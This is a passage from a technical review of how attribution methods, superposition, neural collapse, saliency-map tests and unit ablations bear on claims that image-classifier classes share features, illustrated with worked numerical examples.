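Cain recommends either measures that are unaffected by such changes or a deliberate choice of axes, such as whitening, which rescales the activities so that they vary equally in all directions. Whitening repairs the cosine of activities but does not determine the rotation of the axes. Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses a rotation by looking for axes along which the values are statistically independent. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) find that embeddings become sparse along such axes, and they interpret the cosine as a sum of per-axis similarities. ICA leaves the order, sign and scale of the axes undetermined, but none of these affects a product of activity and weight.

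### Units that respond to several patterns

Even if the axes are fixed, a unit may not correspond to a single pattern. Kim and colleagues say it is widely accepted that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units and so has to store them as overlapping directions.

Suppose a layer with two units stores three features. Wheels have the direction (1, 0), antlers have (0, 1), and masts have (0.71, 0.71). Automobile depends only on wheels, deer only on antlers, and ship only on masts, and each class's weights equal the direction of its feature. The attribution vectors are (1, 0) for automobile, (0, 1) for deer, and (0.5, 0.5) for ship. Ship's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of the other two, even though no two classes share a feature.

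The overlap is arguably real for the network, since in this example a wheel raises the ship logit by 0.71, which an attacker could exploit. Whether the shared unit responds to one pattern or two may not matter for predicting which classes the network will confuse, but it matters for Wei and colleagues' claim, which is about patterns such as wheels.

A first check is to see what activates the units that contribute most to a high cosine, separately for each class. If a unit responds to wheels in automobiles and to masts in ships, the similarity is not evidence of a shared pattern. In a transformer, highlighting the most active parts of the image can mislead, because attention layers mix information from distant parts. Kim and colleagues therefore trace each activation back to the pixels that produced it.

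A sparse autoencoder tackles the overlap directly. It is a small additional network that learns to rewrite each list of activities as a sum of a few directions $d_k$ from a long learned list:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k s_k\, d_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the strength of direction $k$, and $b$ is a constant. Direction $k$ contributes $s_k\,(d_k \cdot w_c)$ to the logit of class $c$. One can average these contributions over each class and compute the same cosines as before. In the example, an autoencoder that found the three directions would have a separate entry for each of wheels, antlers and masts, so all the cosines would be 0. Rotating the layer does not change the cosines if the learned directions rotate with it, because the dot product $d_k \cdot w_c$ stays the same.

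The analyst must still choose how many directions the autoencoder lists. A long list may have separate directions for automobile wheels and truck wheels, which would hide the sharing, and a short one may merge unrelated patterns. It is sensible to report the matrix for several list lengths, along with the share of each logit that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports that its autoencoders failed when applied to a separately trained model, so comparisons between networks also need care. An analyst could compare two checkpoints of one run by training a single autoencoder on activities from both.

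### The geometry of late training

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers long after they had stopped making mistakes on the training pictures. Across seven datasets and three architectures, the last layer approached the same simple arrangement, which they call neural collapse. The activities of all training pictures in a class converge on the class mean. After subtraction of the overall mean, the class means have equal lengths and the cosine between any two of them is

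$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

which is −0.11 for ten classes. The rows of the head line up with these centred means. The centred means add up to zero, so the mean row must also approach zero, in agreement with the argument about weight decay.

In a fully collapsed network, the automobile class is no closer to truck than to frog, whether the network recognises automobiles by their wheels, their roofs or memorised noise. If a network collapses late in training, its attribution cosines could therefore change for reasons that have little to do with the patterns it uses.

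Collapse does not determine the cosines by itself, however, because the arrangement can lie at different angles to the units. Take ten classes and ten units, each active for one class. This network can be fully collapsed, and its CAS is 0. Now take 252 units, one for every way of choosing five of the ten classes, each active for its five. This network can be fully collapsed too, and with suitably scaled weights it gives the same probabilities, but the cosine between any two classes is 4/9, or 0.44, and its CAS is 40. In general, if every combination of $k$ classes has a unit, the cosine is

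$$\frac{k-1}{K-1}$$

and CAS is $K(k-1)$. By this formula, the fall in CAS from 25.6 to 9.0 in Wei and colleagues' main network would correspond to a fall from 3.6 to 1.9 classes per unit. A network could make that change in its last layer while the earlier layers went on detecting wheels for both vehicles.

The formula assumes that the network classifies every picture correctly, but Wei and colleagues' networks misclassified more than half of the attacked pictures. Suppose that each mistake in the network with 252 units moves the activities to those of a random wrong class. CAS then falls from 40 to about 5 at 47.8 per cent accuracy, the robust accuracy of their best checkpoint, and to about 1.5 at 42.5 per cent, that of their last checkpoint. Real mistakes are not random, and CAS was fairly high at epoch 10 despite low accuracy, so misclassification cannot fully explain the changes in CAS.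 It would still be worth computing both matrices on only the pictures that both checkpoints classify correctly.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found neural collapse in adversarial training, on both unaltered and altered training pictures. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, they trained the same type of network as Wei and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with the same bound and the same learning rate cuts. The altered pictures remained more scattered around their class means, but the class means of the two sets ended up in the same arrangement.

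Collapse is a plausible contributor to the fall in CAS, but two facts limit how much it can explain. Su and colleagues trained for 400 epochs to reach it, twice as long as Wei and colleagues, whose last checkpoint may have been only partly collapsed. More importantly, collapse did not occur on altered test pictures, which are the ones CAS uses. It could still affect one of the two factors in each product, because the rows of the head are the same for all pictures. Nobody appears to have measured collapse and CAS together.

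Collapse and CAS would be easy to measure together. At each checkpoint, one can record the angles between the rows of the head and the scatter within classes, and compute the attribution matrix on both training and test pictures. If collapse causes the fall, CAS should change in step with the angles and scatter. Repeating the comparison at an earlier layer would also help, because Su and colleagues found less collapse there.

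A sharper test would measure CAS during training with TRADES, a method that trains the network to classify unaltered pictures correctly and to give similar probabilities when an attack alters them. Su and colleagues found that TRADES produced robust networks that did not show neural collapse but still overfitted. If CAS also falls late in TRADES training, collapse is not necessary for the fall. If CAS instead stays high while robust accuracy drops, then robust overfitting does not require the loss of shared features, which would count against Wei and colleagues' hypothesis.

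### Shared backgrounds

Automobiles and trucks both often appear on roads, and a network can use the road as evidence for either class. Similar attribution vectors could therefore come from shared roads or shared wheels. In the worked example, the vehicles have a cosine of 0.31 because one unit adds 2 to both logits. The cosine would be the same if that unit responded to asphalt instead of wheels. If the network had one unit for each, the cosine would be 0.47. Neither cosine measures how much of the similarity comes from the vehicles themselves.

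Unlike superposition, a shared road is an input pattern that both classes really use. Removing the road would lower both scores, so a study of the network's behaviour should count it, but it should not be described as a shared part of the objects. The distinction matters for robustness, because a network that recognises trucks by the road may fail on a truck in a field. Similarly, two DNA-binding proteins could look related because both bind in accessible regions and the network has learned a pattern common to those regions.

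Using contributions instead of activities solves the problem only for backgrounds that the network ignores. When Kim and colleagues sample activities, they favour places that contribute more to the logits, so that backgrounds such as sky and grass do not dominate. But a background that the network relies on also contributes a lot, so it stays in the sample.

If the test pictures have outlines of the objects, one can paste the objects onto unrelated backgrounds and recompute the matrix. If the cosine between automobiles and trucks stays high, this suggests that the similarity comes from the vehicles. One can also blank out the objects and measure what the backgrounds contribute alone. Both procedures create unusual pictures, which may affect the network in other ways. If there are enough pictures of automobiles and trucks away from roads, it is safer to compare those, using as many pictures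 as in the original comparison.

### What a low correlation leaves open

A low cosine is weak evidence that two classes share no features, because too few images, opposing contributions from other units, or a shift in the head can also lower it.

The network may also combine patterns before the last layer. Suppose one unit becomes active only when a picture contains both wheels and a low roof, and another only when it contains both wheels and a cargo box. The head uses the roof unit for automobile and the cargo unit for truck. The attribution vectors might then be (3, 0) and (0, 3), which have a cosine of 0. Yet painting out the wheels would deactivate both units and remove the evidence for both classes. Centring the rows or finding better axes does not reveal this shared dependence at the penultimate layer, because the wheels no longer have a separate entry there.

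Such combinations may be common in the networks that classify best, since a last layer with a separate group of units for each class is one form of neural collapse. Shared features may still show up in an earlier layer. In genomic work, a low correlation between two proteins at one layer is a poor reason to drop an experiment on whether they bind the same motif.

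## How far attributions show what a model relies on

At the penultimate layer, an attribution vector describes exactly how the head computes a logit. It doesn't show which patterns in the image drive the units, or how the logit would change if those patterns were removed. Suppose someone paints over a truck's wheels in grey. The wheel unit drops from 2 to 0, but the grey panel looks like part of the cargo box and raises the cargo-box unit from 2 to 3. If the wheel unit has a weight of 1 and the cargo-box unit a weight of 1.5, the truck logit falls by only 0.5, although the wheel unit's attribution was 2.

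An exact split also depends on where one starts counting. The usual split measures each activity from zero. One could instead measure it from the unit's average over all classes, $\bar h_j$, which gives the contribution $(h_j - \bar h_j)\,w_{cj}$. These contributions add up just as exactly, to the difference between the logit and its value at average activity. But they change the matrix for the worked example with automobile, truck and cat:

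| Pair | Cosine, measured from zero | Cosine, measured from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile, truck | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Automobile, cat | −0.09 | 0.66 |
| Truck, cat | 0 | 0.66 |

When attributions are measured from the unit's average activation, the fur unit supports "cat" by being unusually active and "automobile" by being unusually inactive. Both attributions are positive, although the classes use fur in opposite ways. Zero is the better baseline for a ReLU unit because it means the unit is off.

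The network is nonlinear before the head, so no way of splitting a class score there is as well justified as the split at the head. Comparing classes by pixels or by the channels of an early layer therefore requires an approximate method. Most evidence about how well these methods work comes from saliency maps.

### Maps of two classes on one picture

CAS compares automobile pictures with truck pictures, while researchers who test saliency maps usually compare one picture's maps for two classes. These comparisons can give different results even when attribution is exact. In the first example, the automobile photograph has contributions of (1.5, 2, 0, 0) for automobile and (1.5, −1, 0, 0) for truck, with a cosine of 0.06. The cosine was 0.36 when the truck vector came from a truck photograph. The low roof counts against "truck" on the automobile photograph, but a truck photograph doesn't have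 one.

The usual criticism of pixel maps is that they look too similar for different classes. In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, Gu and Tresp (2019) examined guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels. They fine-tuned the image network VGG16 on the PASCAL VOC photographs and selected pictures that contain several kinds of object. For each picture, they made one map per object class and compared the maps in pairs. When they recorded only whether each pixel had received any attribution, nearly all pixels matched between maps.

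The average attributions of the two maps in a pair differed by up to 80 per cent of the larger average. Gu and Tresp point out that published figures hide such differences, because the usual display rescales every map to the same range of colours. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation hide them too. If one map is exactly five times the other, the averages differ by 80 per cent, but both measures are 1.

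Shared zeros can produce a high correlation even if the other values are unrelated. Suppose two attribution maps are zero on the same half of the pixels and have independent random values between 0 and 1 on the other half. Their cosine is 0.75 and their Pearson correlation is 0.6. In guided backpropagation, the zeros depend mostly on which ReLUs the picture activates, and those are the same for every class.

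More recent tests have found similar behaviour in other methods. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) compared five methods of the Grad-CAM family on four pretrained networks. For each correctly classified picture, it made maps for the most probable class and the runner-up, then measured the overlap between the top 5 per cent of pixels in each map. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 5 per cent. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50 per cent, which is a lenient standard. On ImageNet, only 10 of the 20 combinations of method and network passed, and Grad-CAM passed on just one network, DenseNet-201.

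Even that success depended on the layer. All five methods met the standard at the last convolution of DenseNet-201, but only one did at the normalisation layer just before the head. Williamson and colleagues attribute the difference to the last convolution having few active channels, which are selective. But that convolution produces only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the head, so its maps, though more specific to a class, leave out most of the evidence behind the network's decision.

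### Telling a faulty method from a shared feature

Software for testing explanations treats high correlation as a defect. In MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework, the class-sensitivity metric correlates the maps for the most and least probable classes of one picture and returns

$$\frac{1 - r}{2}$$

A method scores 0 if the maps are perfectly correlated, 0.5 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are opposite. This score counts a high correlation against the method, while CAS treats it as a fact about the network. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the toolkit compares two classes that should have little in common, such as automobile and frog. If their maps agree, the cause is probably something other than shared features. The runner-up class is a worse choice for testing a method because it is often similar to the top class, with its evidence on the same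 object.

The plain gradient shows where the trouble can come from. Let $J$ be the matrix of rates at which each unit of the penultimate layer changes with each pixel of this picture. The gradient map of class $c$ is then

$$\nabla_x z_c = J^\top w_c$$

Everything in this formula except the row of weights $w_c$ is the same for all classes, so if a few units are far more sensitive to the pixels than the rest, they dominate every class's gradient map. For example, two units might depend on separate pixels and have gradients of length 10 and 1. If one class has weights (1, 3) and another has (1, −3), the cosine between their weight rows is −0.8, but the cosine between their gradient maps is 0.83. The maps are accurate, because both logits respond most to the first unit's pixels, even though the head uses the second unit to separate the classes.

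We can estimate how much agreement comes from $J$ by shuffling the automobile weights among the units to make an invented class, then correlating its map with the real automobile map on the same picture. Repeating this a few dozen times gives the correlation to expect from the picture, the feature extractor and the method alone. The correlation between the automobile and truck maps is evidence that the two classes share something in particular only if it is well above this level. If guided backpropagation gives 0.9 for invented classes and the plain gradient gives 0.1, the high correlation comes from guided backpropagation itself, but if both give 0.9, it comes from the extractor's response to this picture.

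For methods that are linear in the logit, including the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, subtracting the average map over all classes has the same effect as centring the head. For example, if every map has a common part with squared length 9 and a class-specific part with squared length 1, the maps of unrelated classes have a cosine of 0.9. Subtracting the average of 1,000 class maps brings the cosine close to zero.

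Attribution maps for two classes can still coincide when the classes use the same region of the image in opposite ways. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) studied classifiers for 40 facial attributes that differ only in their last-layer weights. On an example face, the maps for "pointy nose" and "big nose" marked the same area, whether they were computed with gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation.

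To compare the outputs, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a code and rebuilds the picture from it. They changed the code until the "pointy nose" output fell, usually by 0.6, and passed the rebuilt face to the other classifiers. The change in the "big nose" output, divided by the change in the "pointy nose" output, averaged −0.86, so when "pointy nose" fell by 0.6, "big nose" typically rose by about 0.5. When they lowered the "big nose" output instead, the corresponding ratio was −0.42.

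If a unit in the penultimate layer favours one attribute and counts against another, its contributions to the two have opposite signs on the same picture. A pixel map that displays only the size of each attribution cannot show this opposition. Keeping the signs would help but may not be enough, since two attributes can depend on different properties of the same pixels, such as the shape and size of a nose. Agreement between pixel maps should therefore be checked against the exact contributions at the penultimate layer before anyone calls it a shared feature.

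Attacked pictures need the same check. Gu and Tresp compared maps of ImageNet pictures before and after an attack changed VGG16's answer, using the class the network predicted each time. With the existing methods, the two maps looked the same. An input-level version of CAS could therefore stay high on attacked pictures even though the network had changed its decision.

### Making the classes compete

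Several methods compare attributions across classes to try to make the maps more specific. Gu and Tresp divide each map by its total in every colour channel, subtract the other class's map and keep the positive values. Altering the pixels this method marked in attacked pictures restored more of VGG16's accuracy than altering those marked by the other methods. Williamson and colleagues take the target class's gradient and remove its component along the average gradient of the three classes most often confused with the target. Their method met the 50 per cent standard on all four networks.

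Subtraction removes exactly the evidence that a study of sharing wants to measure. Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, designed a method that can keep some of it. They make a map $H_c$ for each class in a chosen set of $K$ classes, and apply a softmax across the classes at every pixel $p$:

$$M_c(p) = \frac{e^{H_c(p)/t}}{\sum_k e^{H_k(p)/t}}$$

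The temperature $t$ is 0.1, which makes the softmax sensitive to small differences. A pixel stays in the map of class $c$ only if $M_c(p)$ exceeds $1/K$ by more than 0.01. Its final attribution is $H_c(p)$ multiplied by $M_c(p)$.

Walter and colleagues tested this by joining four ImageNet pictures into a grid and measuring what fraction of each class's positive attribution fell in the correct quarter. A uniform map would score 0.25. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

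| Method | ResNet-50, alone | ResNet-50, with competition | ViT-B/16, alone | ViT-B/16, with competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Gradient times input | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The grid test suits this method because the competing classes were the four in the grid. The average gain for ResNet-50 was only 0.04 on ordinary photographs from the COCO dataset.

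To test whether attributions show what the network uses, Walter and colleagues started from a blurred picture, restored the pixels with the highest attribution, and measured how quickly the network's confidence returned. Competition raised the scores slightly on ResNet-50. On the transformer, it lowered them for three of the five methods and left the other two unchanged. Walter and colleagues suggest that the test gives higher scores to maps that cover the whole object, but competition may also have removed pixels that the network relied on.

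The revised paper, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, appeared at ICML 2026 and reports improvements of up to a factor of two across 18 attribution methods and 7 architectures. Walter and colleagues find that using logits as the attribution target is a main cause of unspecific maps, which agrees with the argument for centring.

One of their examples shows how competition can expose a faulty map. Given a picture of a zebra and a bison, the network assigns "zebra" a probability of 1.00. Guided backpropagation marks pixels for each class. Removing the pixels it marks for "zebra" lowers the probability of "zebra" to 0.00, but so does removing those it marks for "bison". After competition, removing the "zebra" pixels lowers the probability to 0.01, while removing the "bison" pixels leaves it at 0.97. The network was using different parts of the picture for the two classes, which the original maps didn't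 show.

The competing maps are unsuitable for measuring how much two classes share, however, because competition itself reduces the overlap between them. With only two classes, $M_c(p)$ can exceed one half for at most one of them, so no pixel remains in both maps and their cosine similarity is always zero. Adding a third class helps only if the related classes have nearly equal attributions. Suppose a wheel pixel has attributions of 0.6 for automobile, 0.5 for truck and 0 for cat. The softmax gives automobile 0.73 and truck 0.27, so the pixel disappears from the truck map even though it supports both vehicles. It is safer to use competition to find the pixels that distinguish the classes, and to measure what the classes share by correlating the original maps after subtracting the average map.

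Data on known differences between classes would make such comparisons easier to judge. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) subtracts the attribution maps of two bird species and compares the result with the body parts where the species differ. Agreement would make the difference map more credible, but a network may not distinguish the species by the same features as an ornithologist.

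### Randomisation tests

If an attribution map explains a trained network, it should change when someone removes what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues made this a standard test in 2018. They replaced trained weights with random ones and, in a separate experiment, trained networks on random labels. The maps produced by some methods hardly changed.

The test usually starts at the head and randomises one layer after another towards the input, comparing the maps before and after each step. The first step matters most for comparing classes, because classes within one network differ only in their rows of the head. If a method's maps stay the same when those rows are randomised, the method cannot distinguish two classes on the same picture and would produce a high correlation between any pair.

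Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, report that this affects a family of methods that change the rules for passing signals back through the network. They summarise earlier findings that the maps of guided backpropagation, deep Taylor decomposition and several others do not depend on the weights in the classification layers. This is probably too strong for the maps' values, since Gu and Tresp found class differences in the unscaled values of guided backpropagation, but it is nearly true of which pixels the maps highlight.

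Later work has questioned how to interpret the randomisation test. Walter and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues' argument that random layers tend to preserve the scale of activations, so a map can stay similar partly because strong activations remain strong. A method that multiplies by the input will also reproduce the image's outlines in any network. Walter and colleagues therefore compare each method only with its own version after competition. On ResNet-50, competition made the maps of all five methods change more under randomisation, most clearly for guided backpropagation and gradient times input.

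Penultimate-layer attribution passes the head test by construction, because the contribution contains the weight as a factor. Replacing the head's rows with independent random values centred on zero makes the expected cosine between classes zero. But passing shows only that the calculation uses the trained weights, not that two classes share a pattern. For input-level correlations, the test is useful for excluding methods, and anyone who computes a matrix of these correlations should include a version with a random head.

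### What complete attributions cannot determine

Integrated gradients is linear as well as complete, which means that the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of their separate attributions. These properties do not necessarily make the attributions accurate. SHAP also has both properties. It adds the features in every possible order and averages the change in the score that each one causes.

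In 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these properties guarantee little about a network's behaviour, and that very different models can have identical attributions. For families of models as flexible as neural networks, a complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise the score.

A small case shows how this can mislead a comparison of classes. Let $x_1$ be 1 if a picture contains wheels and 0 if it doesn't, let $x_2$ do the same for a road, and let intermediate values stand for partly visible ones. Suppose the automobile score requires both patterns, while either is enough for the truck score:

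$$z_{\text{auto}} = x_1 x_2, \qquad z_{\text{truck}} = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$$

For a picture with both patterns and a baseline with neither, both scores rise from 0 to 1. Along the straight path, where $x_1 = x_2 = \alpha$, the gradient with respect to wheels is $\alpha$ for automobile and $1 - \alpha$ for truck. Each averages 1/2, and the road gives the same result by symmetry. Integrated gradients therefore assigns (0.5, 0.5) to both classes. SHAP gives the same values, so the cosine between the two classes' attributions is 1 with either method.

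Removing the wheels lowers the automobile score from 1 to 0 but leaves the truck score at 1, because the road is still there. Removing the road instead has the same effects. Yet the attribution vectors suggest that both classes rely equally on wheels, and averaging over many such pictures would not reveal the difference. Pictures with wheels and no road would reveal it, because their attributions are (0, 0) for automobile and (1, 0) for truck.

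The theorem concerns what one can infer from attributions alone, and does not show that attributions are usually wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model on suitable inputs. In the example, running the network once with the wheels and once without them answers the question, because each run gives both scores.

This limit applies fully to correlations over pixels and over any earlier layer with a nonlinear path to the logits. It does not apply at the head, where each logit is a weighted sum and each unit's effect is independent of the others. It applies again when the analyst goes from "both classes use this unit" to "both classes need wheels", because the path from wheels to the unit is nonlinear.

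### Tests with planted features

With ordinary pictures, nobody knows for certain which pixels a network uses, so it is hard to tell when an attribution map is wrong. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoided this problem by planting a feature that the network had to use. They randomly labelled pictures of two similar bird species, so the birds themselves no longer helped predict the label. They then altered every picture with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or changing the hue of one region.

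A network that classifies such pictures almost perfectly must rely on the alteration, so all its attribution should fall in the region where alterations can occur. This applies to both labels, because a network can also use the absence of a watermark as evidence.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, 70 of which reached a test accuracy above 95 per cent. On those 70, none of five attribution methods consistently put nearly all its attribution in the right region. SHAP did best, averaging 69 per cent when the region covered 40 per cent of the picture. A uniform map would have scored 40 per cent, so SHAP was roughly halfway between an uninformative map and a perfect one. These results are from 2021, on small, specially trained networks, and don't show how the newer methods would do.

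Attribution outside the region can distort a correlation in either direction. If it follows the edges of the bird, it will be similar for both classes on the same picture and will raise the correlation between their maps. If it is random, it will lower the correlation, as sampling noise does.

Attribution maps can also plausibly highlight features that a network doesn't use. *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* (2021) found that networks trained to separate two classes often relied mainly on the features of one and treated the other as the default. The maps for the default class still highlighted sensible regions, but perturbing those regions did not change the predictions as the maps implied it would. Comparing the two classes' maps would have suggested that each class had its own visual evidence, even though the default class had hardly any.

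Penultimate-layer contributions escape these particular failures, since no method has to trace them back to pixels. Planted features can test the interpretation of a CAS matrix all the same. Suppose one gives random labels from four classes to a set of photographs and adds two small patches as follows:

| Class | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes |
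| 4 | no | no |

Either patch alone narrows the answer to two classes, so a network with much more than 50 per cent accuracy must use both. Classes 1 and 2 share the first patch, and classes 1 and 3 share the second. If the matrix gives these pairs no higher similarity than classes 2 and 3, it fails to reflect sharing that must exist in the network. One likely reason would be a unit that responds only to the two patches together. Liu and colleagues used artificial DNA sequences with a similar design, and their result depended on the sign rule. Running the test on the architecture under study would show which choices recover the known pattern before anyone applies them to classes whose shared features are unknown.

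### Disagreement between methods

Two reputable attribution methods often select different pixels for the same prediction. In 2022, Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem and proposed ways to measure it. One is to calculate the share of top features that two explanations have in common. Williamson and colleagues later applied this measure to pairs of classes.

Attribution methods sometimes disagree because they measure different things, but even a single method can give opposite results when a setting changes. Suppose a picture has one white pixel, of value 1, and one black pixel, of value 0. Let the automobile score be the first value minus the second, and the truck score the sum of the two. With an all-black baseline, integrated gradients gives (1, 0) for both classes, and the cosine is 1. With an all-white baseline, it gives (0, 1) for automobile and (0, −1) for truck,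 and the cosine is −1. The results differ because only pixels that differ from the baseline can receive attribution, so each baseline leaves out one of the two pixels. Since the baseline can change the sign of a correlation between integrated-gradients maps, readers can't interpret the correlation properly unless the study names the baseline.

Other disagreements arise because some methods explain the whole network while others explain only its last part, which is much easier, as *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) points out. When the paper compared methods at the same layer, the differences between some of them essentially vanished.

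Resolution has a similar effect. A common test checks whether the highest point of a map lies on the object. Methods that score whole patches of a picture can give hundreds or thousands of pixels the same highest score, and the test usually counts a success if any of these pixels lies on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) corrected for this by picking one of the pixels at random, which removed most of the advantage of two patch-based methods, LIME and KernelSHAP. When it averaged every map over squares of 16 by 16 pixels, the scores of the leading methods moved closer together. The best method still varied with the network.

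Coarser maps also raise the correlation between classes. If one class's attribution falls on a single pixel and another's on the pixel next to it, their cosine is 0 at full resolution but rises to 1 after averaging over a square that contains both. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels but only 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A difference between similarities computed with Grad-CAM and with integrated gradients can therefore count as disagreement about the network only if both use the same layer and the same grid.

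If the methods still disagree when compared on equal terms, the correlation between classes depends as much on the chosen method as on the network, and it should be reported alongside the other methods' results. If they agree, the result is more credible, but methods that multiply by the same input or pass through the same ReLUs can agree because of those shared steps, which also make unrelated classes look alike. At the penultimate layer, the contribution methods agree automatically once they use the same baseline, so their agreement there adds no evidence that the classes share a feature.

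## Testing the result by removing units and by independent measures

If automobile and truck have similar attribution vectors, some units support both classes. Removing those units shows how much the network's answers depend on them. This test requires little beyond what is needed to compute the matrix.

### Which margins should fall

In the worked example with automobile, truck and cat, the average automobile picture has logits of 5 for automobile, 0 for truck and −4 for cat. Its margin, the lead of the correct logit over a rival's, is 5 over truck and 9 over cat. Setting unit $j$ to zero changes the margin of class $i$ over class $k$ by

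$$-h_j\,(w_{ij} - w_{kj})$$

| Unit removed | Automobile's margin over truck | Automobile's margin over cat |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 9 |
| wheels | 5 | 5 |
| curved roof | 0 | 4 |

Removing the wheel unit lowers the automobile and truck logits by 2 each, so the margin between them stays at 5. The cat logit rises by 2, so the margin over cat drops from 9 to 5. Shared features should therefore help the network distinguish the pair from other classes, but not from each other. An analyst who expected the network to classify automobiles as trucks once the wheel unit was removed would wrongly conclude that it had not used the wheels. Removing the roof unit, by contrast, leaves automobile and truck tied.

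The prediction is exact only if the unit has the same weight for both classes, which the attribution vectors don't guarantee. Suppose a unit has an activity of 2 on automobiles and 6 on trucks, with weights of 3 for automobile and 1 for truck. It contributes 6 to each class on that class's own pictures, so it counts as perfectly shared in the cosine. But in the removal test, removing it lowers the automobile's margin over truck by 4 on automobile pictures and raises the truck's margin over automobile by 12 on truck pictures.

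### An ablation protocol

For one pair of classes, the test could run as follows:

1. Centre the rows of the head, and divide the test pictures of every class at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, compute the two attribution vectors and rank the units by the smaller of their two contributions.
3. On the second half, remove the top unit, then the top two, four, eight and so on. Each time, record the margins over every rival and the class of every wrong answer.
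4. Do the same with 100 random sets of units of equal size, matched for mean activity on the two classes.
5. Do the same with units that contribute strongly to only one of the two classes.

Ranking units by the smaller of their two contributions finds those that matter to both classes. Ranking by the product would score a unit with contributions of 10 and 0.4 the same as one with 2 and 2, because both products are 4. Choosing the units on one half of the data and testing them on the other keeps contributions that were large by chance from inflating the result.

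The random sets show how much damage to expect from removing equally active units. Matching for activity isn't enough, because a random unit may have small weights, and removing it would then do little whether or not the ranked units are shared. The one-class units in step 5, like the ranked units, have large contributions. If the ranked units are shared, removing them should mainly hurt the margins over third classes, while removing the one-class units should also hurt the margin within the pair.

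At the penultimate layer, the change in the mean margins can be calculated from the saved class means and the head, so comparing it with the measured change checks the code. The effect on accuracy is harder to predict because it depends on how the margins vary between pictures and on which rival is closest. If an attack can lower any margin by 6, it can already raise the truck score above the automobile score for the average automobile in the example. Removing the wheels lets the attack raise the cat score above it too, but accuracy stays the same because the picture was already misclassified. It is therefore better to run attacks towards each rival separately and count the successes.

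Adversarial images also have to be generated again after each removal. Images made to fool the intact network may be less effective against the changed one, which would make robust accuracy look too high.

If robust overfitting comes from losing shared features, removing the shared units from the best checkpoint should reduce robust accuracy more than removing either kind of control unit. The reverse test, on the last checkpoint, is to multiply the head's weights for the shared units by 1.5 or 2. This should restore some robustness if the units still respond to the right patterns but contribute too little. If no multiplier helps, the units may have stopped responding to those patterns, or the explanation may be wrong.

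### What replaces the removed activity

Zero is a natural replacement for a unit's activation directly after a ReLU. Elsewhere, it may be an unusual value that carries information to later layers. Scholte, Losch and colleagues (2017) avoid zeroing for this reason in *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions*.

A common alternative to zeroing a unit is to replace its activity with its mean over all classes. In the worked example, the wheel unit's mean is 4/3. Using this value in every picture lowers the automobile's margin over cat from 9 to 7.67, compared with 5 after zeroing. It also lowers the cat's margin over automobile from 6.25 to 3.58, because it raises the cat's wheel activity from zero, whereas zeroing leaves the cat unchanged. Mean replacement removes information about the absence of wheels as well as their presence, so it suits measuring how much the network uses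 the unit overall. Zeroing is better suited to finding what supports the two vehicles.

Both methods give the unit one fixed value. A third option is to copy its activity from a randomly chosen picture of another class. Each value is then realistic, although its combination with the other units' activity may still be unusual. If the main result changes sign between methods, it depends on the replacement value as much as on the unit.

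### When other units compensate

The linear head cannot compensate for a missing unit, since the other units' contributions stay the same. But the network can compensate for a unit removed from an earlier layer. Suppose two channels both detect wheels with an activity of 1, and a later unit computes $\min(1, a + b)$ from them. Removing either channel leaves the later unit at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. Removing one channel at a time would therefore show no effect, even though the pair carries all the evidence for wheels.

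Scholte and colleagues found that most units in the fully connected layers of their networks contributed little individually. They attribute this to the large number of units and to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units so that the network depends less on any one of them. Removing groups of units is more informative in such networks, and researchers can compare the joint effect with the sum of the individual effects.

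In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to do two additions at once, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each. They looked for the weights that each addition needed. When they removed one addition's weights from the hidden layers but left the input and output layers whole, accuracy was still around 90 per cent on both additions. The network apparently contained other weights that could do the same job, though Csordás and colleagues say the cause is unclear. Accuracy that survives a removal is therefore poor evidence that the intact network didn't use the removed part.

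### Studies that measured sharing by intervention

Scholte and colleagues measured how much each unit contributed to each of its network's two tasks. They trained two versions of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on the same set of about half a million ImageNet photographs, each overlaid with a three-letter label. Both networks sorted the objects into 234 narrow classes. One also sorted them into 15 broad classes, a closely related task, and the other identified which of 15 labels was on the photograph.

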